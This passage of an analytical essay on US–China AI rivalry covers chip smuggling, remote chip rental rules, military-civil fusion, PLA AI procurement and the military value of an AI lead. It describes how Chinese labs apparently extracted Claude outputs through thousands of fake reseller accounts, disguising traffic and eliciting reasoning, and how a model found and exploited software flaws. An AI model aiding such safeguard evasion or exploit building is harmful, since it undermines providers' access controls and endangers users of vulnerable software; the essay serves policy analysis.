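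This evidence should change someone's mind only to the extent that it is more likely if China wants to overtake the United States than if it merely wants to develop. The talent programmes are almost equally likely in either case, perhaps 95% and 90%, a ratio of about 1.06. The thefts are only slightly stronger evidence, because Ding wanted to be rich, Huawei wanted to sell telecoms equipment and the pigment case had nothing to do with AI, so a ratio of 1.1 seems fair. The travel limits are stronger evidence, since a country interested only in development has less reason to treat its AI researchers as holders of state secrets. But fear of arrest could also explain the limits, so their ratio is probably no more than 1.5.

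The likelihood ratios for the three kinds of evidence multiply to about 1.75. Someone who began with even odds that China seeks to overtake the US should move to about 64%, and someone who was already 80% sure after reading Beijing's plans should move to about 87%. The ratios are rough judgements, and if all three kinds of evidence share a cause, 1.75 is too high. A proven case of Chinese intelligence officers targeting the training methods or weights of an American frontier model would be much stronger evidence than anything the courts have established so far.

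## Chip smuggling and copying of American models

Chinese laboratories can gain a lot from American AI by buying smuggled chips, renting chips in another country, or putting questions to an American model through false accounts and training their own models on the answers. None of these methods requires a spy or a disloyal engineer. There is good evidence that companies have used all three, but much less that Beijing told them to.

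### Smuggled servers

AI chips mostly travel inside servers, and a smuggler needs a plausible buyer outside China to order the servers. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Supermicro, with conspiring to use such a buyer. They also charged a manager in the company's Taiwan office and a broker, Ting-Wei Sun.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for itself, and that a shipping firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. When the manufacturer's auditors visited in August 2025, the conspirators showed them thousands of non-working replicas. Before a later government inspection, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another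 broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

The $2.5 billion usually given as the value of the scheme is what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that billions of dollars' worth went to China, but they gave a figure for only one period when they announced the charges, at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025. An eight-chip server costs very roughly $300,000 to $500,000, so $510 million would buy 8,000 to 14,000 chips and $2.5 billion would buy 40,000 to 67,000. The larger number of chips is enough to train a strong model, though the leading American laboratories already had clusters of 100,000 chips in 2024.

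Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The admission is credible because it goes against Nvidia's interest, but it leaves the number of smuggled chips unknown. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. He also said Nvidia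 had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the Justice Department is investigating (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

### Renting chips abroad

Megaspeed also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, as Tang (2026) explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Until recently, a Chinese company that rented chips this way had little need to smuggle them, because American rules covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. Anthropic's *2028* paper cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in the region.

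The Commerce Department closed much of this gap in two steps. Its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), issued guidance on 31 May telling exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to another country. However, a foreign company could still buy the chips and rent them out.

The November rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), deals with those landlords. Since 19 November, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, so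 the limit equals about 760 H100s.

Seven hundred chips are far too few to train a frontier model. A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips in each of many separate data centres, which would be a poor way to train a large model but a reasonable way to run one. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

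Nvidia had already begun to put pressure on foreign cloud companies. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had told them to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, which would still let them earn up to 49% there.

The earlier rentals may not have broken any rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the Commerce Department's claims about their legal status contestable. If the rentals were legal, "evasion" is too strong a word, because Alibaba and ByteDance were using an option that Washington had left open.

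### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how Chinese laboratories obtain these answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a laboratory there gets access through a reseller that runs large numbers of fake accounts and replaces any that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratory's questions with other customers' requests to disguise them.

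The laboratory picks a skill it wants, such as coding, and sends the American model thousands of variations on the same kind of question. Worked solutions are more useful than bare answers because they give the model being trained more to imitate. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

The laboratory then turns the best answers into training examples. These training sets can be small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated them with another OpenAI model and made 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

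Training makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For a teacher's answer of n tokens, training tries to reduce the loss

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

where p₁ is the probability the student gave to the teacher's first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. A token the student thought had a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises that chance to 50%, the token adds only 0.7. After many such adjustments, the student tends to approach similar problems the way the teacher does.

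A laboratory can also have the teacher model grade the student model's attempts at a problem. The student tries each problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that the teacher graded highly. Anthropic says DeepSeek also used Claude this way. The method takes more computing than imitation because the student has to generate all the attempts, so distillation reduces a laboratory's need for chips but doesn't remove it.

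### The accusations

Anthropic made the most detailed accusation of copying in February 2026. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

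If the answers MiniMax collected from Claude averaged 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, a typical list price for Claude Sonnet, they would have cost about $390,000 in total, not counting the prompts. That is very little for a company training large models. Anthropic says that it identified the companies from internet addresses, payment methods and other account data, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same activity. But Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and it published no logs that outsiders could check.

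On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the three companies Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that the six extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

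Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. They say DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is open-weight, so nobody needs a false account to use it. These problems don't make the main accusation false, but the advisory is an intelligence judgement that no court has tested.

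Some Chinese researchers have disclosed distillation in their own papers. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. Papers like this show that Chinese companies distil American models, but not that they use false accounts to do it.

### The defence of distillation

Distillation is common around the world and is not in itself illegal, as Reuters noted in its November review. American laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Through their contract terms, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. Anthropic's *2028* paper suggested a law to clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal, which suggests that existing law is unclear.

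In Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitment, according to an American official quoted in AsiaOne. Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not justify the use of false accounts.

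People close to the subject disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. The same American official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, including better engineering, algorithms and data. Chan (2026) told Congress that distillation can improve a model only so far. He pointed to original work that American researchers recognise, such as DeepSeek's method for handling long texts with less computation, which Z.ai and others have adopted.

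The size of the gap doesn't show how much Chinese laboratories depend on copying. A laboratory that relied on it would trail the model it copied by the few months it takes to collect the answers and train on them, but a good laboratory that read the published research and worked hard might trail by as much. The volume of copying is a little more informative. MiniMax accounted for nearly 80% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, yet Moonshot has the best Chinese model. Moonshot's lag at release also shrank between July and November, after Anthropic had spent months strengthening its defences. Either those defences don't work well or copying is not the main reason for Moonshot's progress. Distillation probably saves Chinese laboratories time and money on particular skills, especially coding, but the American government has not shown that they would fall far behind without it.

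### Profit and state direction

Companies have good reason to do this without government orders. The New York prosecutors said the Supermicro conspirators acted to "drive sales and generate revenues". They charged an American citizen and two citizens of Taiwan. A Chinese company that is short of chips will pay well for them whether or not it cares about national power.

The three agencies wrote that the distillation took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than saying Beijing directed it. Reuters found that government documents encourage distillation because it makes AI cheaper for factories, but do not tell companies to copy American models. State institutions do benefit from the copying. Chinese military researchers have trained systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models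 to train defence systems* (2026). Beijing watches its AI companies closely enough to restrict their employees' travel, so it could probably stop much of the copying. The evidence suggests that it tolerates the copying and is happy with the results.

Who ordered a smuggled chip hardly matters for export controls, since the chip works equally well regardless, but it matters a great deal to anyone using the smuggling as evidence of what the Chinese state intends.

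### What China did when Washington loosened chip sales

A better test of Beijing's attitude came when Washington offered chips openly. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for certain chips with case-by-case review, making it possible for Nvidia to sell the H200 to China. If the Chinese state exploited every opening, it would have bought as many H200s as it could.

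Six months later, only a "very small quantity" had reached China, an American official told Congress (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then, Beijing was preparing to let companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek buy H200s. *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies would have to say how many they wanted and why, and that the total might be under 200,000. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

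By November about 600,000 H200s had piled up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is at least nine times as many chips as $2.5 billion of smuggled servers would contain. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing's approval was the only remaining obstacle.

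Beijing had a domestic chip industry to protect. According to Chan, Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to make 500,000. Cheap access to 600,000 H200s would have taken many of their customers. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing had allowed limited purchases to relieve a temporary shortage of training chips, while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

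Chinese companies tried to use the opening, but their government mostly stopped them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing takes whatever Washington leaves available.

The test is imperfect, though, because refusing the H200 did Chinese companies relatively little harm while they could rent newer and faster chips in Malaysia. Refusal will hurt them more under the November rule. If Beijing releases the Hong Kong stockpile once the licence deadline passes in February, its earlier restraint will look like a preference it could act on because its companies had other sources. The case that Beijing puts independence ahead of speed will be much stronger if the chips stay in their warehouses.

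## Military-civil fusion and the Chinese military's use of AI

The third premise of the case is that China's civilian AI reaches its military and security organs. American chip controls rest partly on the belief that the People's Liberation Army will soon be able to do whatever Alibaba or DeepSeek can do with the chips. The premise holds up because the PLA buys AI from hundreds of companies and universities and can download many of the best Chinese models for free. American officials often support it by citing military-civil fusion, which some of them have described as a law forcing Chinese companies to hand their technology to the army, although no such law exists.

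### How the policy developed

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of making civilian technology, firms and universities serve military needs, and vice versa. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, to help the economy and make the factories more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the present name in 2007. Xi Jinping made fusion a national strategy in 2015, and in January 2017 the Party set up a central commission for it, chaired by Xi. Xi is more interested than Deng was in moving technology from civilian companies to the military, because those companies now have much of the best of it.

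The commission sets the direction and other bodies do the work. The Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, has departments that fund research and buy equipment. A civilian agency, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence, licenses arms suppliers and supports defence work at universities. Provinces and cities run industrial parks and investment funds. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai counted more than 35 such funds, with planned capital of about $68.5 billion. They warned that some had not spent the money they raised and others may have claimed more than they had.

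Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues say that the reasons are unclear and that the goals have not changed. One likely reason is that the name had become a liability, as "Thousand Talents" had. In May 2020 the Trump administration ordered officials to refuse or cancel visas for students from Chinese universities involved in the policy. How often the phrase appears in recent documents is therefore a poor measure of Beijing's interest in the policy.

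### What Chinese law requires

China's legislature had a draft law on military-civil fusion by 2018 but had made little progress with it by 2020, and Chinese experts complained that the lack of a law was holding the policy back. As vice-president, Mike Pence said that companies in China had to share their technology with the military "by law and presidential fiat". Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said much the same. The investor Peter Thiel claimed that an amendment to China's constitution required this sharing. Kania and Laskai found that Thiel had apparently confused the national constitution with the Communist Party's, which binds only Party members and mentions military-civil fusion once, in a list of strategies that also includes revitalising the countryside.

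China does have laws that impose broad duties on companies:

- The National Defence Law of 1997 provides for punishing anyone who refuses to perform "national defense obligations".
- The National Security Law of 2015 gives citizens and companies "duties and obligations to safeguard national security".
- The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work.
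- The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property once it has ordered a mobilisation.

None of these laws creates a general duty to give the PLA technology in peacetime. The intelligence law would give the Ministry of State Security a strong claim to a foreign user's DeepSeek chat records, but if the navy wanted a better sonar model, it would normally have to find a supplier and pay. However, the laws are vague enough that an official could interpret them more broadly, and a company would have little hope of persuading a Chinese court to intervene.

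CNAS accepts that the government or the PLA can use pressure outside the law to get something it badly wants from a company. Companies sometimes resist. When the internet regulator asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi at first held back and then delivered the data printed on paper. Alibaba and Tencent initially refused to give the central bank data for a credit-scoring scheme. Such resistance has limits, and in 2022 the internet regulator fined Didi 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for breaking data laws.

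Kania and Laskai also argue that coercion can't produce a working partnership, because a modern weapon has tens of thousands of parts from thousands of suppliers. That argument is good for fighter aircraft but weaker for AI models, because a model's weights are files that an official could order a company to copy onto a disk. The PLA would still need engineers to adapt the model and computers to run it, so it would usually get more from a willing contractor.

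"Fusion" can mean a power to compel companies, a way of buying from them, or a hope that the civilian and defence economies will merge. China's power to compel companies is large but poorly defined, and the government seems to use it selectively. The merger is still mostly a hope, and outsiders can measure only the buying.

### Intelligentized warfare

PLA writers describe their force's modernisation in three stages: "mechanization" (adding modern machinery), "informatization" (adding networks and data) and "intelligentization" (adding AI and other new technologies). "Intelligentized warfare" is their term for war in which AI shapes how forces find targets, make decisions and strike. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that the PLA is working on the second and third stages at once.

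The PLA regards information as the decisive element in modern war. In what it calls system destruction warfare, it plans to paralyse an enemy by hitting the sensors, communications and command posts that hold its forces together. Its "core operational concept", multi-domain precision warfare, is to use AI to find those weak points and direct attacks on them.

An attack on a fleet at sea would begin with satellites, drones and underwater microphones, each giving a partial and noisy picture. One program would clean up the weak signals, and another would merge them into a single track for each ship. An image-recognition model would identify the ships. A decision-support system, which is software that recommends actions to a commander, would then suggest the best target, such as a radar aircraft or a communications relay, and the weapon to use. After the strike, another model would estimate the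 damage from images. Other armed forces have some form of every step, including in the American Maven system, and the PLA hopes to do them all faster than its opponent.

Unusually, the PLA wants decision-support systems partly because its leaders do not fully trust their officers' judgement and think the software could compensate. A common PLA self-criticism, known as the "five incapables", is that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises.

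### What the PLA buys

The PLA publishes many of its contracts, and researchers at CSET have used them for three studies. The first, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), examined 343 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. It found that the PLA was investing in autonomous undersea vehicles and in ways to jam and blind American sensors and networks. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies. The study estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI.

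For their 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues used keywords and a language model to identify 2,857 AI-related contract awards published between January 2023 and December 2024, and checked a sample by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. China's military budget is several hundred billion dollars a year, so the published AI contracts amount to about 0.1 per cent of it.

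The newer total covers only contracts that the PLA chose to publish with a price, while the $1.6 billion in *Harnessed Lightning* was an estimate of all AI spending, so the difference does not mean that spending has fallen since 2020. The number of published awards grew from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, and their value grew by 12.5%. McFaul and colleagues report the increase in number as 16%, but their counts give 20%.

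They then looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts:

| Supplier | Organisations | Known value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Companies reporting no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Companies that report no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, a figure that people who think fusion is working tend to cite. Two thirds of these companies were founded after 2010. They received only 26% of the money, while state-owned enterprises received 63%. Eleven of the top 15 suppliers were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with long-standing defence ties. The leading one, the electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts.

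Some of the newcomers are also closer to the state than the category suggests. McFaul and colleagues present Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, as a model of what Beijing wants from fusion. It sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale was one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system. But Tengden's founder had been a senior designer at a state-owned aircraft institute, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in the company. iFlytek Digital, the newcomer with the most contracts, won 20, including one for a speech-processing and translation system. It was once a subsidiary of iFlytek, which built voice-recognition tools for police surveillance.

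The evidence about universities is harder to dismiss. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua won seven, including one for software that generates virtual targets for testing drones. East China Normal University won five, although an Australian think tank's guide to Chinese universities rates it low risk for military ties. Foreign researchers who work with such universities may be helping the PLA without knowing it.

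For the 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 public PLA requests from the same two years, instead of awarded contracts. They used an OpenAI model to sort and translate the requests, then read a large subset themselves. They found a persistent interest in tracking ships and submarines, where the United States has an advantage. In one request, the PLA asked for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In another, it asked for a system to make deepfakes from a library of material in at least ten languages. Many requests offered small sums and gave contractors only three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

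The requests show what the PLA wants, but Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell which ones led to working systems. They found no requests for major weapons, which the PLA presumably buys in secret. The requests are no longer online, and the study cites none of them individually, so outsiders can't easily check the most striking examples. Dividing 2,857 awards by 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, because the requests include early notices of intent and the PLA does not publish every award. Both studies count anything that might support AI, including virtual-reality platforms and data collection, so some of what they count is ordinary computing.

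### DeepSeek and other commercial models

Large language models first became widely useful during the period these studies cover. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for DeepSeek's models and for chips from Nvidia and AMD. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that private firms had won more of the PLA's contracts for DeepSeek-based tools than state-owned enterprises, and that some military institutions were already running pilots. Anthropic goes further and writes that the PLA has deployed DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support hacking.

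In June 2025 a State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and that its name appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry. These records are better evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models than that the company helps it, because the models are open-weight and a contractor can download one, adapt it and install it on a military network without asking DeepSeek. Of the 338 suppliers in the 2025 study, only five were headquartered in Zhejiang province, where both DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. The PLA seems to get the best models mostly through firms other than their developers.

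Chinese military researchers have also used American models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers at institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Science had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on Meta's open-weight Llama. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that some have also distilled OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models. The researchers could have obtained these models without military-civil fusion.

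The Pentagon's latest annual report on Chinese military power, published on 23 December 2025, lists three military uses for language models, according to DefenseScoop (2025): writing code for cyber operations, answering questions for decision-makers, and tailoring fake content for influence operations. The report also says that military-civil fusion gives the PLA "an opportunity to incorporate recent private sector AI breakthroughs into military systems", which does not mean that the PLA has already fielded such systems.

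Probasco and colleagues conclude from the requests for DeepSeek that looser export controls would help the PLA, because DeepSeek trained its models on American chips. The argument is sound but incomplete. Controls can slow development of the next model and limit how many copies the PLA can run, but they can't take back weights that are already public. Anthropic thinks that Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models closed. If they do, the PLA will have to get those models from the companies, whose willingness to cooperate will matter much more than it does now.

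### What holds the PLA back

Chinese experts are often harsh critics of the PLA. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews 59 Chinese-language journal articles on the obstacles to intelligentized warfare. The experts worried that the PLA had trouble collecting and managing useful military data, that it lacked good ways to test AI systems, and that commanders could not trust systems whose reasoning they did not understand. They also feared that an enemy would attack the networks that military AI depends on.

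The data problem exists partly because China has not fought a major war since 1979. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) takes its title from a phrase used in China for the bad habits of a force that has gone so long without one. Such a force has few recordings of real enemy radars, real jamming or its own officers' decisions under fire. Exercises and simulations can fill some of the gap, which may be why simulation software appears so often among the contracts. But a model trained on exercises could learn the PLA's assumptions about war, which may not hold in a real one.

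Command is another difficulty, because political officers share authority with commanders. Software that speeds up decisions is less useful if an officer then has to wait for approval from above. The PLA could respond by using AI to centralise command, leaving more decisions to fewer people. Some of the decision-support systems it has requested would serve that purpose. Centralisation might suit the Party, but it would make headquarters a more valuable target, and a software error would affect more units.

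Xi's purges have made it harder to judge how well these efforts are going. According to Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, the Pentagon's report described widespread removals of generals and admirals, some not previously public. Two of the most prominent targets of the purges had run the PLA's weapons buying. The Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, for bribery in 2024, and in January 2026 Beijing announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, then the PLA's most senior general. Officers who fear investigation may be slow to sign contracts with unfamiliar companies. But the old corruption favoured large state-owned companies, so removing it could eventually help newcomers.

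Kania and Laskai concluded in 2021 that military-civil fusion was "primarily aspirational". They cited Chinese experts' estimate that only 2% of private high-tech companies did any defence work in 2019, up from less than 1% in 2010. Suppliers needed licences that were slow to obtain, and the rules excluded companies with foreign investors from the most sensitive work. Some of these barriers remain. Many of the requests in the 2026 study were open only to companies at least three years old, which would have excluded DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023.

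The newer studies weaken their conclusion but don't overturn it. Hundreds of new companies now win AI contracts, more than the 2021 picture suggested, though most of the contracts are small. McFaul and colleagues do not claim that fusion policy caused the change, since China's technology sector was growing quickly anyway. Kania herself sounded more concerned two years later. In her testimony to a congressional commission, *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), she called fusion an important part of Beijing's plan to catch up with the United States and then overtake it. She thought it might matter most in new fields such as AI and robotics, where the old arms makers have less of a head start. Fusion also has the best chance of working in AI software, which needs fewer suppliers and factories than a missile does.

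### The Pentagon buys AI too

The obvious objection is that the United States does the same thing. American companies and universities worked with the military on the internet, GPS and the integrated circuit. Chinese scholars also use their term for military-civil fusion to describe the American system, and according to Kania and Laskai, Chinese leaders and experts think the United States has the highest level of it. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The four ceilings total $800 million, more than the known value of all 2,090 priced contracts in the PLA study. The ceilings are not actual spending, and the study does not include the PLA's secret contracts, but it would be hard to argue from public evidence that China's leading AI companies are closer to their military than America's are.

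This objection refutes the common claim that military-civil fusion proves Beijing has unusually aggressive intentions, since any country with a strong technology industry would want its armed forces to benefit from it. The third premise still holds, because it requires only that Chinese civilian AI reach the PLA. If anything, the comparison strengthens the premise by suggesting that civilian AI reaches the armed forces in any country that has both.

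The two countries still differ in what happens when a company refuses a military request. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The US government has strong legal powers, including a 1950 law that can make companies put defence orders first, and its treatment of Anthropic shows that it will penalise a company for refusing. But American companies can fight the military in court and in the press, whereas a Chinese company can delay, or hand over its data on paper, but could not openly defy the PLA and expect to survive. This difference matters much less for translation software or sonar analysis, because plenty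 of companies in both countries want the work.

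## What a lead in AI would do to the military balance

The fourth premise is only that if civilian AI reaches the armed forces of both countries, the country with better AI should be somewhat stronger as a result. Good evidence supports this, most of it from hacking and code-breaking. People who want the United States to hurry to AGI usually expect a lead to do much more and leave the other side unable to fight back, but that is still a forecast.

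### Marginal, lasting and decisive advantages

A marginal advantage improves a country's odds in some kinds of fighting, but its rival can still resist and will soon catch up. A lasting advantage takes the rival many years to copy. Arbel and Tokson give stealth aircraft as an example. The American F-117 became operational in 1983, and China had no stealth fighter in service until 2017. A decisive advantage leaves the rival unable to resist.

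Even an enormous advantage may not be decisive. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, yet the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States then had about 50 bombs, and using them would have started a war that Washington didn't want.

Any of these advantages would make the fourth premise true, but only a decisive one would support the dominance doctrine, the view that the first country to reach superintelligence will neutralise every opponent.

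### The usable window

An army can't use a better model until it has turned the model into something its soldiers or hackers can work with. The simplest estimate of how long a lead is useful is therefore

usable window = lead − time needed to field the capability

If a country has a seven-month lead in AI and takes two months to field a weapon that uses its best model, it has the weapon for five months before its rival has an equally good model. If fielding takes 24 months, there is no such window, because the rival has an equally good model 17 months before the weapon is ready.

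Anthropic claims that a government could field new capabilities in "weeks, not years", which would mean that a country could use nearly all of its lead. The company applies this claim to hacking, autonomous targeting and coordinating drone swarms, but it gives no example of an army moving that fast.

The subtraction assumes that the window closes once the rival has a matching model. This is roughly right for software flaws, because the rival can then find and fix the same flaws. It is wrong for drones, since the rival has to field its own drones too. In that case the advantage lasts for

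lead + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

If both countries need 24 months, the leader still gets a seven-month advantage, but two years later. If the leader needs 24 months and the rival only 12, the leader's advantage is 7 + 12 − 24 = −5 months, so the rival has its drones five months earlier despite its worse model. A short lead in models therefore gives little military advantage to a country that is slow to use them.

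### Claude Mythos Preview and software flaws

Hacking is the best case for Anthropic's claim about speed. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe testing the model by putting a program and its source code on an isolated system and asking it to find a security flaw. The model ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, read the code, and ran the program to check its guesses. Another copy of the model then reviewed each report.

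The model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines remotely. The thousand runs that uncovered it cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

To break into a computer, an attacker also needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in Firefox but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning. Breaking into a defended military network takes more than one exploit, but a military could plausibly field a tool like this in "weeks".

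Anthropic used its head start mostly for defence. Through Project Glasswing, it gave companies and open-source developers early access so they could fix flaws before other models found them. At the announcement, more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet. Anthropic's *2028* paper quotes a Chinese analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

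A government with first access has to choose whether to repair each flaw or keep it secret for an attack. The two countries run much of the same software, so repairing a flaw in Firefox protects users in both, while keeping it secret leaves the attacker's own citizens exposed. A Chinese government that got such a model first might well choose attack more often than Anthropic did, which is the main reason it matters who is first.

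First access doesn't last long. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that free models had already closed the gap. If the six-to-seven-month lag in cybersecurity applied to Mythos, its exclusive period ended in October or early November. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. This doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos, because a fix shows where the flaw was, which makes the task easier than finding unknown flaws.

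Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (August 2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including Microsoft, thought organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

The best reason to think that a lead of a few months matters is that network access gained during the lead can outlast it. In 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese state hacking group known as Volt Typhoon had stayed inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years. A country that was better at hacking for six months could use that time to get into power grids and ports, and keep that access for later.

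### A Chinese campaign that used Claude

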